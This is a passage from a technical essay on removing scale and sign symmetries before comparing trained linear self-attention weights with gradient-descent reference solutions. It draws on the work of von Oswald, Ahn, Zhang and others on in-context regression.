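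For a single linear head, this correction removes only the free factor. If training had ended at W_KQ/s and sW_PV, the mean of the diagonal would have been β/s and the corrected matrices would have been the same, even for negative s. For example, a layer with diag(−1.9, −2.1, 0) and +0.2 has β = −2, but it computes the same function as the original and has the same corrected weights.

The rule needs a diagonal whose mean is well away from zero. For example, the matrix diag(1, −0.9, 0) has β = 0.05, and dividing by β gives diag(20, −18, 0). The conclusion that such a layer isn't running plain gradient descent is still right, but the size of the discrepancy means little.

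A smaller problem is that von Oswald and colleagues describe β only as the mean of the diagonal, without specifying whether it includes the last entry. They want the corrected W_KQ to match an identity matrix except for that entry, which is zero. Including it lowers β to 4/3 ≈ 1.33 in the example, and the corrected weights become diag(1.43, 1.58, 0) and −0.27. A layer that was within 5% of the reference then appears about 50% off. The effect shrinks as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs, as in most of their experiments, the nonzero diagonal entries of a perfect layer would be 1.1 after correction instead of 1.

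Leaving the last entry out seems clearly better. The query's label slot contains 0, so in a single layer the last column of W_KQ has no effect on the prediction, and training does not push it toward any particular value. Including it in the average would make β depend partly on the random initial weights.

The choice matters much less for weight interpolation, which is what von Oswald and colleagues use β for. Take a trained layer that matches the reference except that its W_KQ is k times too large and its W_PV k times too small. Averaging the two sets of weights multiplies the layer's step by

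(1 + k)(1 + 1/k)/4.

For k = 1.1 this is 1.002, and for k = 1.5 it is only 1.04. For k = 100 it is about 25, so some correction is necessary. For k = −1 it is 0, because the two layers cancel although they compute the same function. Interpolation therefore needs the right sign and roughly the right size, while an entry-by-entry comparison needs a more accurate correction.

### Fitting the best factor

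Another option is to leave the weights alone and ask how close W_KQ comes to *some* multiple of the reference. For a matrix M with d rows and columns, Ahn and colleagues use

Dist(M, I) = min over α of ‖M − αI‖/‖M‖,

where I is the identity matrix. The best α is the mean of M's diagonal, so on the block of W_KQ that handles the inputs it is the same number as β with the zero left out. In the example M = diag(1.9, 2.1) and α = 2. What remains is diag(−0.1, 0.1), with norm 0.141. Dividing by ‖M‖ = 2.83 gives a Dist of about 0.05.

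To see what Dist keeps, expand the square. Writing tr M for the sum of M's diagonal,

‖M − αI‖² = ‖M‖² − 2α tr M + α²d.

At α = tr M/d this equals ‖M‖² − (tr M)²/d. Dividing by ‖M‖² gives

Dist² = 1 − (tr M)²/(d‖M‖²).

The fraction on the right is the squared cosine of the angle between M and I, if we treat each matrix as a vector of its entries. Dist is therefore the sine of that angle. In the example, the angle is just under 3 degrees. Dist runs from 0 for any multiple of the identity to 1 for a matrix whose diagonal sums to zero. A 5 × 5 matrix of random normal numbers typically has a Dist of about 0.98.

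Multiplying M by any nonzero number, including a negative one, doesn't change the sine, so I, 100I and −I all have a Dist of exactly zero. This loses real information in the experiments of Ahn and colleagues, because they don't train W_PV in full. In the simplest version, they set its last entry to 1 and its other entries to 0, and write the input block of W_KQ as −A. Rescaling W_PV then can't offset a change in the scale of A, and the size of A is the step size.

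With 20 examples of five standard normal inputs and a standard normal w, their formula for the best single layer gives A = 20/26 · I, or about 0.77 · I, and the expected squared error is 1.15. Doubling A raises the error to 5, the same as always predicting zero. Reversing the sign of A makes the layer step away from the answer and raises the error to 16.5. Dist is 0 for all three layers despite these differences in error.

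Ahn and colleagues say that they measure similarity up to scaling, and Dist suits the theorem they test with it because the theorem leaves one number per layer unspecified. Without other evidence, a low Dist value doesn't support a claim that a layer takes a step of the right size, or even in the right direction.

The β correction keeps this information by moving it into W_PV. If the example's W_KQ changes sign but W_PV stays at −0.2, the layer steps the wrong way, but Dist is still 0.05. With β = −2, the corrected W_KQ is diag(0.95, 1.05, 0) and the corrected W_PV is +0.4, which has the wrong sign.

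Dist also works with reference solutions other than the identity. Some of the algorithms studied by Ahn and colleagues are forms of preconditioned gradient descent, which takes steps of different sizes in different directions. For these, the reference is a multiple of Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix Σ. Before computing Dist, Ahn and colleagues multiply A by the square root of Σ on both sides, which turns Σ⁻¹ into the identity. The inputs in their experiments had variances of 1, 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and 1 along five directions. With these variances, the Dist between Σ⁻¹ and the identity is 0.78, so plain and preconditioned gradient descent are easy to tell apart.

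A large Dist may also come from the architecture. If the keys and queries have length r, W_KQ has rank at most r, and Dist can't fall below √(1 − r/d). With ten inputs and keys of length five, the minimum is 0.71, so training can't bring the head to the identity.

### Cosine similarity and unit norm

Cosine similarity compares two matrices after dividing each by its norm. When one of them is the identity, it gives nearly the same information as Dist, because the two measures are the cosine and sine of the same angle. Unlike Dist, cosine similarity keeps the sign, so −I has a cosine similarity of −1 with I.

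Near a perfect match, cosine similarity makes errors look smaller than Dist does. The example's W_KQ has a cosine of 0.999 with the reference, although its entries are 5% off. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to a Dist of 0.31.

Scaling both W_KQ and W_PV to unit norm causes a more serious problem in linear self-attention. It removes two scale factors when only one is arbitrary, and the other is the step size. Reporting the product of the two norms restores the step size, and this product doesn't change when scale moves from one matrix to the other. The product is 2.83 · 0.2 = 0.57 for the trained layer and 1.41 · 0.44 = 0.62 for the reference, the same 9% gap as with the β correction.

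Scaling to unit norm does not remove the shared sign ambiguity. An equivalent copy with both signs flipped has cosines of −1 and −1 with the reference, which looks like total disagreement. Multiplying the two cosines solves this, because the product is positive for the copy and negative for a layer that steps in the wrong direction.

One can also take cosines of what the networks compute. Von Oswald and colleagues compare the derivative of the prediction with respect to the query's inputs, which in a single linear layer is the w that the layer has fitted to the examples. ICLR Blogposts' re-implementation of their work, *understanding icl*, does the same. No parameter symmetry changes this derivative, so it needs no scale correction. But a fitted w with the right direction and half the right length still has a cosine of 1 with the correct w, which is presumably why both works also report the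 ordinary distance between the two vectors.

That distance is reliable only if the reference's own step size, η, is well chosen. With a poor η, a correctly trained layer would look wrong by distance even though its cosines were perfect. Von Oswald and colleagues searched for the η with the lowest error on 10,000 tasks, but the re-implementation shows that a formula gives the best value without a search.

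### Balancing norms, rows and columns

The methods so far measure trained weights against a particular reference solution. Balancing doesn't need one. For two matrices A and B that can trade a positive factor, Kim divides A by

c = √(‖A‖/‖B‖)

and multiplies B by it, after which both have the same norm. He proves that exactly one point among all the rescaled versions has this property, so that any two versions end up with identical weights. His aim was to restart training runs from a common state, but the same step works before a comparison.

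In the example, c = √(2.83/0.2) = 3.76, which gives diag(0.505, 0.558, 0) and −0.753. The reference must be balanced too, and becomes diag(0.558, 0.558, 0) and −0.789. The 9% difference in step size remains, but is now spread over the two matrices, at roughly 5% each. This is harder to interpret than the result of the β correction, which leaves the whole difference in one entry. Balancing also doesn't determine the shared sign, because c is always positive.

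Balancing works well for a ReLU unit. The unit (3, −2, 1, 4) from the beginning and its two rescaled copies all become (3.10, −2.07, 1.03, 3.87) when we balance the incoming weights, including the bias, against the outgoing weight.

Equalizing the norms of whole query and key matrices works badly because it can miss rescalings of individual coordinates. If W_Q and W_K both start as the 2×2 identity, doubling the first query coordinate and halving the second, while doing the opposite to the keys, leaves the attention scores unchanged. The new matrices, diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2), have equal norms, so the rule leaves them as they are. One therefore has to balance each coordinate pair separately with rotary positions, and each hidden unit separately with SwiGLU.

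A stronger kind of balancing acts on the rows and columns of a single matrix. Ding (2026), in *A Mesoscopic View of Transformer Weights Through Row and Column Scale Fields*, writes a weight matrix as

W = s · D_r · Z · D_c.

Here s is the root mean square of all the entries, D_r and D_c are diagonal matrices of positive row and column factors, and Z is what remains. To find Z, one rescales the rows to a root mean square of 1, then the columns, and repeats until every row and column has a root mean square of 1.

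Ding keeps all four parts of his decomposition and studies the row and column scales as well as Z. Comparing only Z with a reference solution would lose a lot of information. A diagonal matrix with positive entries has one nonzero number in each row, and balancing sets these numbers to the same value, so in two dimensions diag(1.9, 2.1) and diag(1, 100) both become √2 · I. Ahn and colleagues wanted to measure the difference between preconditioned and plain gradient descent. If the inputs vary independently, Σ⁻¹ is also diagonal, and comparing only Z would reduce the 0.78 that separated the two methods to zero.

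Ding found something similar by editing the weights of a trained model. Shifting scale between paired matrices preserved the computation, but making a pair's channels equally strong raised the loss, even though the matrices' norms and their Z stayed the same. A channel's strength relative to its neighbours is therefore part of what the network learned, however the two matrices share that strength.

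### Canonical forms

A canonical form is a rule that picks one representative from each set of equivalent weights, so that two networks are equivalent exactly when their representatives are the same. The β correction is a canonical form for a single linear head, provided β isn't zero.

For the four matrices of an attention head, the natural candidate is the singular value decomposition. It writes W_KQ as U D Vᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and D is a diagonal matrix of nonnegative numbers, the singular values, in decreasing order. One can then set

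W_Q = √D Vᵀ,  W_K = √D Uᵀ,

which multiply out to W_KQ again. This pair is balanced in a strong sense: W_Q W_Qᵀ equals W_K W_Kᵀ, not just in overall size but entry by entry. At full rank, that condition alone reduces the free invertible matrix to a rotation or reflection, and sorting the singular values removes most of what is left. According to a result of Kobayashi and colleagues that Ding cites, training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) brings the two matrices into this kind of balance wherever it settles.

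If the singular values are all different, the representative is unique except for the sign of each pair of vectors. If some are equal, the vectors that belong to them can be rotated freely. The reference solution for gradient descent is the worst case, since all nonzero singular values of diag(1, 1, 0) are equal.

Small training errors then determine which singular vectors the decomposition returns. For example, one head might have the input block diag(1.9, 2.1), and another a block with 2 in both diagonal entries and 0.1 in the other two. Both blocks are within 5% of 2I and have singular values 2.1 and 1.9, and their cosine similarity is 0.998. But the singular vectors of the first lie along the axes and those of the second at 45 degrees to them, so the two canonical query matrices have a cosine similarity of at most 0.71. A researcher who compared these matrices would conclude that two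 nearly identical heads work differently.

Comparing only the singular values avoids this problem but creates a worse one. A matrix that rotates every vector by 90 degrees has the same singular values as the identity. If a head's W_KQ is that rotation, an example whose input vector points in the same direction as the query's gets a score of zero, which is not what gradient descent would give. For this reference solution, comparing W_KQ itself seems to be enough.

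### Correcting too much or too little

If a scale correction removes more variation than the true symmetries account for, networks that compute different functions can look alike, and the test may confirm a false claim. A correction that removes too little can make networks that compute the same function look different, so a true claim may fail the test. The table applies several corrections to variants of the example. In every row, the reference solution is diag(1, 1, 0) with −0.44, and the last column gives the cosines of W_KQ and W_PV with that solution.

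| Trained layer | W_KQ; last entry of W_PV | After the β correction | Dist of input block | Cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | diag(1.9, 2.1, 0); −0.2 | diag(0.95, 1.05, 0); −0.4 | 0.05 | 0.999; 1 |
| Same function, both signs flipped | diag(−1.9, −2.1, 0); 0.2 | diag(0.95, 1.05, 0); −0.4 | 0.05 | −0.999; −1 |
| Step in the wrong direction | diag(−1.9, −2.1, 0); −0.2 | diag(0.95, 1.05, 0); 0.4 | 0.05 | −0.999; 1 |
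| Step twice as long | diag(1.9, 2.1, 0); −0.4 | diag(0.95, 1.05, 0); −0.8 | 0.05 | 0.999; 1 |
| Unequal steps for the two inputs | diag(1, 3, 0); −0.2 | diag(0.5, 1.5, 0); −0.4 | 0.45 | 0.89; 1 |

Dist gives the first four layers the same score, although they compute three different functions. The cosines do not detect the doubled step, and they also separate the original from its exact copy. Only the β correction groups the layers correctly.

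It still isn't the best choice for every network, because the symmetries depend on the architecture. For example, it changes what a softmax attention layer computes. For a softmax layer with two heads, von Oswald and colleagues instead multiply each head's W_KQ by the last diagonal entry of its W_PV and look at the resulting matrices. In the linear example, these products don't depend on s. They give diag(−0.38, −0.42, 0), to compare with diag(−0.44, −0.44, 0), so one matrix shows both direction and step size. With softmax this is only an approximation. One factor per layer can be too few in networks with several different layers, where von Oswald and colleagues found that β worked for only some random seeds.

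Under-correction can also come from entries that the task doesn't constrain. The training error in the regression task depends only on the query's label entry, so in a single layer, every row of W_PV except the last has no effect on it. The last column of W_KQ has no effect on it either. Changing these entries isn't a parameter symmetry, because it alters other parts of the layer's output. But if a researcher expects zeros there and counts nonzero values as errors, two layers with identical predictions can get very different scores.

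Under-correction and over-correction are both easy to check for before any comparison with a reference solution. To check for under-correction, one can apply a random known symmetry to the trained weights, such as s = −7. The corrected result should stay the same. To check for over-correction, one can double W_PV or flip its sign without compensating elsewhere. This changes the network's predictions, so the corrected result should change too.

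## A trained attention layer compared with one step of gradient descent

The best-known comparison of trained weights with a reference solution concerns in-context learning, a transformer's ability to learn a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Von Oswald and colleagues (released 2022, presented at ICML 2023) proposed that transformers do this by running gradient descent on the examples. For a single layer of linear self-attention, they could check the proposal against the trained weights, and theorists have since derived the weights that the best such layer must have.

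### The task

The task is the regression problem from the running example. Each of the N examples is a token (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the query is the token (x, 0). Each task has its own hidden w, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the labels yᵢ = w·xᵢ contain no noise. Most experiments use ten examples with ten inputs each, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

Ten noise-free examples determine ten unknown weights exactly, so a powerful enough algorithm would make no error. One step of gradient descent from w = 0, even with the best step size, removes only about half of the squared error of always predicting zero. A layer that takes one gradient step should therefore do badly on this task by a predictable amount.

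### Why the layer takes a gradient step

Proposition 1 of the paper gives the hand-built matrices. W_K and W_Q both keep a token's inputs and replace its label with 0. W_V writes zeros into the input slots and w₀·x − y into the label slot, where w₀ is the starting point of gradient descent. W_P multiplies everything by η/N.

Gradient descent works on the squared error over the examples,

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

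Its gradient at w₀ is (1/N) Σᵢ (w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ, so one step of size η changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) Σᵢ (w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

Now take any token (xⱼ, yⱼ) and follow it through the layer. Its query is (xⱼ, 0) and the key of example i is (xᵢ, 0), so the score is xᵢ·xⱼ. The value of example i is (0, w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ). Multiplying the values by the scores, adding them up and applying W_P puts the following number into the label slot:

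(η/N) Σᵢ (w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·xⱼ) = −Δw·xⱼ.

The layer adds this to the token, so yⱼ becomes yⱼ − Δw·xⱼ and the inputs stay as they were.

This changes the labels, whereas gradient descent changes w, but the errors come out the same. The updated model's error on the old label is

(w₀ + Δw)·xⱼ − yⱼ = w₀·xⱼ − (yⱼ − Δw·xⱼ),

which is the old model's error on the new label. A second layer with the same matrices would therefore take the next gradient step.

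The query's label slot starts at −w₀·x and ends at −(w₀ + Δw)·x. Reversing the sign of the result gives the updated model's prediction. In the experiments w₀ is 0, so the slot starts at 0, and the products W_KQ and W_PV reduce to the two diagonal matrices of the running example. The query's value is then also 0, so whether the query supplies information to the layer makes no difference.

For example, let w = (2, −1), with the examples x₁ = (1, 0), y₁ = 2 and x₂ = (1, 1), y₂ = 1. With η = 1, one step of gradient descent moves the weights from 0 to ½[2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1)] = (1.5, 0.5). For the query (2, 1), this model predicts 3.5, while the right answer is 3. The attention layer gives the two examples scores of 2 and 3 and values of −2 and −1. Multiplying each score by its value and adding the products gives −7. Halving that and reversing the sign gives 3.5, the same prediction as gradient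 descent.

### Training the layer and tuning the reference

Von Oswald and colleagues trained the layer from very small random weights with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step for each weight separately. Every training step used 2,048 newly drawn tasks. They ran the experiment with five random seeds.

The reference solution has one free number, the step size η, which was chosen by searching for the value with the lowest error. This is fair, because the attention layer is also trained to minimise the error, but it means some agreement in step size is built in. The theory described below predicts the step size without any fitting.

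The paper's description of the data also seems to be wrong. With inputs between −1 and 1, the best η is about 1.5 and the expected squared error is 1.65, but the paper gives the loss of gradient descent as about 0.2. Inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, with the squared error halved, would give 0.21. The narrower range would also fit the eigenvalues the paper reports for its inputs. The comparison is unaffected, because the trained layer and the reference were given the same data. However, the best η for the narrower range is about 6.1, so anyone checking the last entry of W_PV against a formula needs to know which range was used.

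### Comparing predictions

After training, the researchers compared the layer with the reference on 10,000 new tasks. They measured the distance between the two models' predictions, and both the cosine similarity and the distance between their sensitivities (the derivatives that give each model's fitted w). The models aligned almost perfectly, and their losses were identical at several problem sizes.

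A separate experiment shows that networks can fail these comparisons. The researchers trained layers on a fixed set of tasks, and layers trained on very few tasks did not align with gradient descent. With more than 2,048 tasks, the alignment was almost perfect.

Equal losses are weaker evidence than equal sensitivities because the loss barely changes near the best step size. A layer whose step is 10% too long has a loss only about 1% higher, while the distance between the fitted w's would reflect the full 10%.

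### Inputs unlike those in training

Two algorithms could agree on familiar tasks and disagree elsewhere, so von Oswald and colleagues also changed the tasks after training. When they widened the range of the inputs, the layer and the reference got worse in the same way, because a step size tuned to small inputs is too large for bigger ones. If the range doubles, the reference's squared error becomes about five times that of always predicting zero. A more adaptable algorithm would not fail like this, so the shared failure is fairly convincing evidence that the two use the same algorithm. They also behaved alike when the researchers rescaled the hidden w, or drew the inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions.

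For a single linear layer, though, these tests provide limited evidence. Suppose the layer computes some multiple of Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x). Doubling w then doubles every label and every prediction, so the squared error quadruples regardless of the multiple. The test can still reveal terms of a different form. If the bottom row of W_KQ weren't zero, for instance, the prediction would contain squared labels and would grow faster than w. The results suggest that such terms are small.

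Applying the layer repeatedly is a more demanding test. The researchers fed the layer's output back into it up to 50 times, as if it were taking 50 gradient steps. The training loss measured only the query's prediction after one pass. In later passes the layer must also have updated the examples' labels correctly, and weight entries that had no effect on the training loss begin to matter. For example, the last column of W_KQ multiplies the query's label slot, which contains 0 only in the first pass.

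When applied repeatedly with their original step sizes, both the layer and the reference quickly diverged. The largest eigenvalue of the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ measures the curvature in the steepest direction, and repeated gradient descent is stable only if η times this eigenvalue is below 2. On the narrower input range, the product reaches about 2.8 in the steepest tasks. The researchers therefore multiplied every update by a damping factor. With a factor of 0.75, both methods lowered the loss steadily, and by the same amount, over 50 steps. With other factors, gradient descent was slightly more robust than the trained layer. So the trained layer is very close to the reference but probably not identical, and the small differences build up over many passes.

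### Averaging the weights

All of these tests compare the two networks' behavior. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that the underlying algorithms could still differ, so they also compared the weights.

The main test was weight interpolation, which other researchers had used to compare networks from different training runs after reordering their hidden units to match. Here it meant averaging the trained W_KQ with the reference W_KQ, and the trained W_PV with the reference W_PV, then measuring the loss of the resulting layer. If both layers store the same computation in the same form, their average should perform it just as well.

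Without a scale correction, even a layer that implements the gradient step exactly can fail the test. If its W_KQ and W_PV are s and 1/s times their reference values, averaging each matrix with its reference gives (1 + s)/2 and (1 + 1/s)/2 times the reference. The step size is then multiplied by the product of these, (1 + s)²/(4s), which is the factor from the last section.

The table shows what this does to the error with ten examples and ten uniform inputs.

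| s | Step size of the averaged layer, relative to the reference | Squared error, relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 3.03 | 5.2 |

At s = 10, the average of two layers that compute exactly the same function does worse than always predicting zero.

After the β correction, the averaged layer had the same loss as the trained layer and as gradient descent. When plotted, the corrected matrices also looked just like the reference solution.

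The paper describes the weights as approximately coinciding and supports this with pictures and losses, not a measured distance between matrices. The table shows that a leftover factor of two in scale would raise the loss by only 2%, so the interpolation test can rule out only large differences. The pictures are better evidence that individual entries agree.

### The best possible layer

Is this match a lucky outcome of training, or does the task require it? Ahn and colleagues answered this for Gaussian inputs by finding weights that give the lowest possible error. Let the inputs have variances λ₁, …, λ_d along d perpendicular directions, and let w be standard normal. In the best layer, W_PV has a single nonzero entry, in the label slot. The block of W_KQ that handles the inputs multiplies direction i by

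1 / [ (1 + 1/N) λᵢ + (λ₁ + … + λ_d)/N ],

leaving aside the sign convention and the factor that can move between the two matrices. Such a layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent.

If the inputs are standard normal, every λᵢ is 1 and the expression is the same in all directions:

N/(N + d + 1).

The preconditioning disappears, and what remains is plain gradient descent with this step size.

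A short calculation shows where the number comes from. Write S for the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the examples. A step of size a from zero gives the model aSw, because the average of yᵢxᵢ is Sw. For a standard normal query, the expected squared error is the average of |w − aSw|², which works out to

d · [1 − 2a + a²(N + d + 1)/N].

With infinitely many examples, S would be the identity matrix, the last fraction would be 1, and a step of size 1 would give w exactly. With few examples, S fluctuates around the identity, and a large step amplifies the fluctuations. The error is smallest at a = N/(N + d + 1).

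For 20 examples with five inputs, this is the step size of 0.77 from the last section. With this prediction, we can test the size of the weights as well as their shape. The test uses the product of the mean diagonal entry of W_KQ's input block and the last entry of W_PV. The scale symmetry doesn't affect this product, which should be 0.77 in absolute value if the layer divides its sums by N. A layer whose weights had the right shape but a product of 1 would take steps 30% too long, and its squared error would be 1.5 instead of 1.15.

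Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, find the same step size for a slightly different task, in which the network must output w itself. They also show that one step leaves a large error in w when the number of examples is roughly proportional to the number of inputs.

The formula assumes normally distributed inputs. For ten examples with ten inputs, it gives a best step size of 0.476, but if the inputs are uniform with the same variance, the best step size is 0.505. The difference is only 6%, but an entry-by-entry comparison could detect it. Computing the reference for the distribution used in the experiment is safer.

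### Choosing the right reference

The choice of reference matters more when the variances are unequal. For 20 examples whose inputs have variances of 1, 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and 1, the result of Ahn and colleagues implies that the best layer multiplies the five directions by about 0.82, 0.82, 2.3, 4.3 and 0.82. The inverse variances, which one might expect the layer to use, are 1, 1, 4, 16 and 1. The second term in the denominator shrinks the steps in directions where the inputs vary little. Ahn and colleagues compare it to a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting a small sample too closely.

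If a researcher used the inverse variances as the reference, a perfectly trained layer would have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that reference. The layer's entry for the fourth direction would be much too small to match, and rescaling could not fix the mismatch.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that the inverse variances are the right reference for a different distribution of w, in which w varies most in the directions where the inputs vary least, so that every direction contributes equally to the labels. Both theorems describe one step of preconditioned gradient descent on Gaussian inputs, but they predict different weights. The claim that the layer runs preconditioned gradient descent is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies the preconditioner that the tasks require.

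Ahn and colleagues also studied a layer that applies ReLU to each attention score. For standard normal inputs, and assuming that the last row of W_KQ is zero, the best matrices have the same shape as before but different scales. With 20 examples and five inputs, the product of the two scales should be 1.21 instead of 0.77. This layer gives zero weight to every example whose inner product with the query is negative, so it isn't taking a gradient step on linear regression. Yet under a measure that compares only shape, such as Dist, both layers would match the gradient-descent reference perfectly.

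### Could other weights do equally well?

Finding one set of best weights doesn't by itself exclude others that work differently. Mahankali and colleagues proved that a single linear layer reaches the lowest error if and only if the model it fits to the examples is

η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

with one particular η. This is one gradient step from zero.

The proof starts from the ideal predictor, which is ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) because the labels can be noisy. Ridge regression requires inverting a matrix built from the inputs. A single linear layer can't do that, because it only multiplies and adds entries of its tokens, so the next step is to find which of the simple expressions it can compute comes closest to ridge regression.

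This follows from two symmetries of the data. Reversing the signs of w and the noise reverses all the labels and gives an equally likely dataset, so terms that change sign with the labels average to zero. Rotating all the inputs also leaves the distribution unchanged, so the relevant average matrices must be unchanged by every rotation, and only multiples of the identity are.

The theorem concerns the function that the layer computes, but one can get from there to the weights. As in any single linear head, each contribution of an example (x, y) determines its two factors up to scale and order. For the k-th coordinate of the fitted model the contribution has to be ηyxₖ, so the last row of W_PV and the k-th column of W_KQ must supply y and xₖ between them. The last row of W_PV is the same for every k. If there are at least two inputs, it can't be a multiple of both x₁ and x₂, so it must supply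 the y. This gives the reference solution, up to the factor s. (With only one input, the two roles can be swapped.)

So with two or more inputs, every layer that reaches the lowest error has the reference's weights in all the entries that affect the prediction, once scale is removed. This makes the single layer a good place to check a scale correction. If training has reached the lowest error and the corrected weights still don't match, the correction or the reference must be wrong. The weight comparison is also less independent of the behavioural tests than it looks, because if the trained layer had agreed with gradient descent on every possible input, its weights would have had to match too.

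Noise changes the size of the weights but not their shape. If the noise has variance σ², the value of η in the theorem corresponds to a step size of

N/(N + d + 1 + σ²),

which for 20 examples, five inputs and a noise variance of 1 is 0.74 instead of 0.77.

Mahankali and colleagues show that even if the labels come from a deep neural network with random weights, the best layer still takes one gradient step on linear regression, though perhaps with a different step size. They suggest that this is because the architecture can't use any more complicated structure. Finding gradient descent in such a layer is therefore stronger evidence about what linear attention can do than about the tasks it was trained on.

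### Whether training finds these weights

The results so far describe the best weights, but training could get stuck before reaching them. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that training does reach them under certain conditions. The proof covers gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the average error over infinitely many tasks. W_PV starts with a single nonzero entry σ in the label slot, and W_KQ starts with a block of norm σ that never gives a negative score between a token and itself. If σ is small enough (below about 0.83 for 20 standard normal examples with five inputs each), training converges to the lowest error.

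The theorem also predicts the raw scale of the weights. In the same example, W_KQ converges to 0.59 times the identity on the inputs, and the last entry of W_PV converges to 1.31. Their product is 0.77, as expected. The two matrices have equal norms, since 0.59 · √5 is also 1.31.

The two matrices have equal norms because they started with equal norms. Increasing W_KQ by a tiny percentage and decreasing W_PV by the same percentage doesn't change the error, so gradient flow changes their squared norms at the same rate, and the difference between the squared norms stays constant. In this setting, the arbitrary factor s therefore depends on how the weights were initialized. If W_KQ had started with a larger norm than W_PV, it would have ended with a larger norm too, even if the final layer computed the same function.

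Von Oswald and colleagues trained with Adam, finite batches, four separate matrices and unstructured random starting weights. These conditions differ from the theorem's, and Zhang and colleagues leave other starting points to future work. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the experiments would succeed, so they had to establish that themselves. It also doesn't predict their raw scales, which the scale correction deals with.

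Zhang and colleagues note one remaining difference between their limit and the hand-built weights. With standard normal inputs, their limit contains the identity multiplied by 1/(1 + (d + 1)/N), while the hand-built weights contain the identity itself. This factor equals N/(N + d + 1), the same value as before, and Proposition 1 leaves the step size η open, so setting η to this value removes the difference.

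Their formula also explains why the trained layer failed on larger inputs. The layer's weights contain a fixed correction for the input variances in training, so the correction is wrong when those variances change. For example, if every input doubles in size, a layer trained and tested on many examples fits 4w instead of w. Such a layer still works well when w is unlike any in the training data, because its weights are not tuned to any particular direction or size of w.

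The number of examples used in training also affects the layer's step size. The layer studied by Zhang and colleagues averages over however many examples it receives. Suppose it was trained on 20 examples, each with five standard normal inputs, and then receives an unlimited number. The average of xᵢxᵢᵀ becomes the identity, so the best step size is 1. But the layer still takes a step of 0.77, so its estimate converges to 0.77w, which underestimates every weight by 23%.

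## When the scalings of several layers interact

In a single layer of linear self-attention, the trained weights differ from the reference solution by one free scaling factor, and dividing by the mean of the diagonal removes it. A network with several layers has one such factor per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues corrected each factor in the same way, which was enough when all the layers shared their weights, but usually not when each layer had its own.

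### Gradient descent that also changes the inputs

Stacking K copies of the single-layer reference solution gives K steps of gradient descent. The trained K-layer models generally did better than that. Von Oswald and colleagues explain the gain by a variant of gradient descent that they call GD++. Starting from w = 0, its matrices are

W_KQ = diag(1, …, 1, 0),  W_PV = diag(−γ, …, −γ, −η/N).

Only the −γ entries are new. The layer still takes a gradient step by updating the labels, but it also replaces each token's input x, including the query's, by

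x − γ Σᵢ (xᵢ·x) xᵢ.

The sum is largest in directions where the examples' inputs are large, so the layer shrinks the inputs most along those directions. With γ = 0.1 and two examples whose inputs are (2, 0) and (0, 1), the first input becomes (2, 0) − 0.1·4·(2, 0) = (1.2, 0) and the second becomes (0, 0.9). The sum of squared inputs falls from 4 to 1.44 along the first axis and from 1 to 0.81 along the second.

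The new inputs help gradient descent because it uses the same step size in every direction. With the original inputs, a step size small enough for the first axis is too small for the second, and the best compromise leaves the error in w along both axes 60% as large as it was before the step. With the new inputs, the best step size leaves 28%.

In general, if the matrix Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ has the eigenvalue μ in some direction, one GD++ layer changes it to

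μ(1 − γμ)².

Von Oswald and colleagues measured the range of these eigenvalues over 10,000 tasks and compared it with the γ they found in trained two-layer models. With 25 examples per task, the eigenvalues ranged from about 0.10 to 7.7, a ratio of 80, and the trained γ was 0.099. At that γ, the formula reduces the ratio to about 16. With 100 examples, the trained γ was 0.029, which reduces the ratio from 6.0 to 2.1. A much larger γ would be harmful, because the formula maps an eigenvalue of 1/γ to zero, which erases that direction from the inputs. The largest eigenvalue stayed below 1/γ in all four settings they tried.

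### Shared weights and separate weights

A looped model applies one layer several times. The two-pass looped model behaved like plain gradient descent early in training but later matched GD++ with a tuned η and γ instead. After the β correction, von Oswald and colleagues could average the trained weights with the GD++ weights and still get a network that performed well. The same worked for a ten-pass model. For a three-pass model, they show pictures of the corrected matrices, in which all the diagonal entries of W_PV except the last have the same size, as GD++ requires.

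They also trained a five-layer model with separate weights. To match it, they had to give GD++ a separate η and γ for each layer, ten numbers in all. The predictions then aligned almost perfectly, and the loss was close to zero. The five-layer model outperformed the looped model with ten passes, which they attribute to having separate values in each layer. But averaging its weights with those of GD++ increased the loss. They attribute this to scalings that "influence each other across layer", and add that interpolation succeeded only for some random seeds. They left the search for a better correction to future work.

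The interpolation may have failed because the five-layer model runs a different algorithm that gives nearly the same predictions, or because the correction missed some freedom in the weights. Von Oswald and colleagues don't work out which scalings interact, but their equations and those of Ahn and colleagues are enough to find some candidates. The calculations below for steps that change places and for shrunken inputs are derived from those equations, and neither paper reports them as results.

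### Steps that can change places

Consider first a network whose layers leave the inputs unchanged (γ = 0). Ahn and colleagues prove that each layer then takes one gradient step, possibly preconditioned. Let λ be an eigenvalue of the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the examples. A plain step of size a multiplies the error in w along that direction by 1 − aλ, so two steps multiply it by

(1 − a₁λ)(1 − a₂λ).

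The order of the two factors doesn't matter, so networks with steps (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) both multiply the error by 1 − 2λ + 0.75λ², whatever the examples are, and compute the same function. Their average has steps (1, 1) and multiplies the error by (1 − λ)² instead.

| λ | Steps (0.5, 1.5) | Steps (1.5, 0.5) | Average: steps (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
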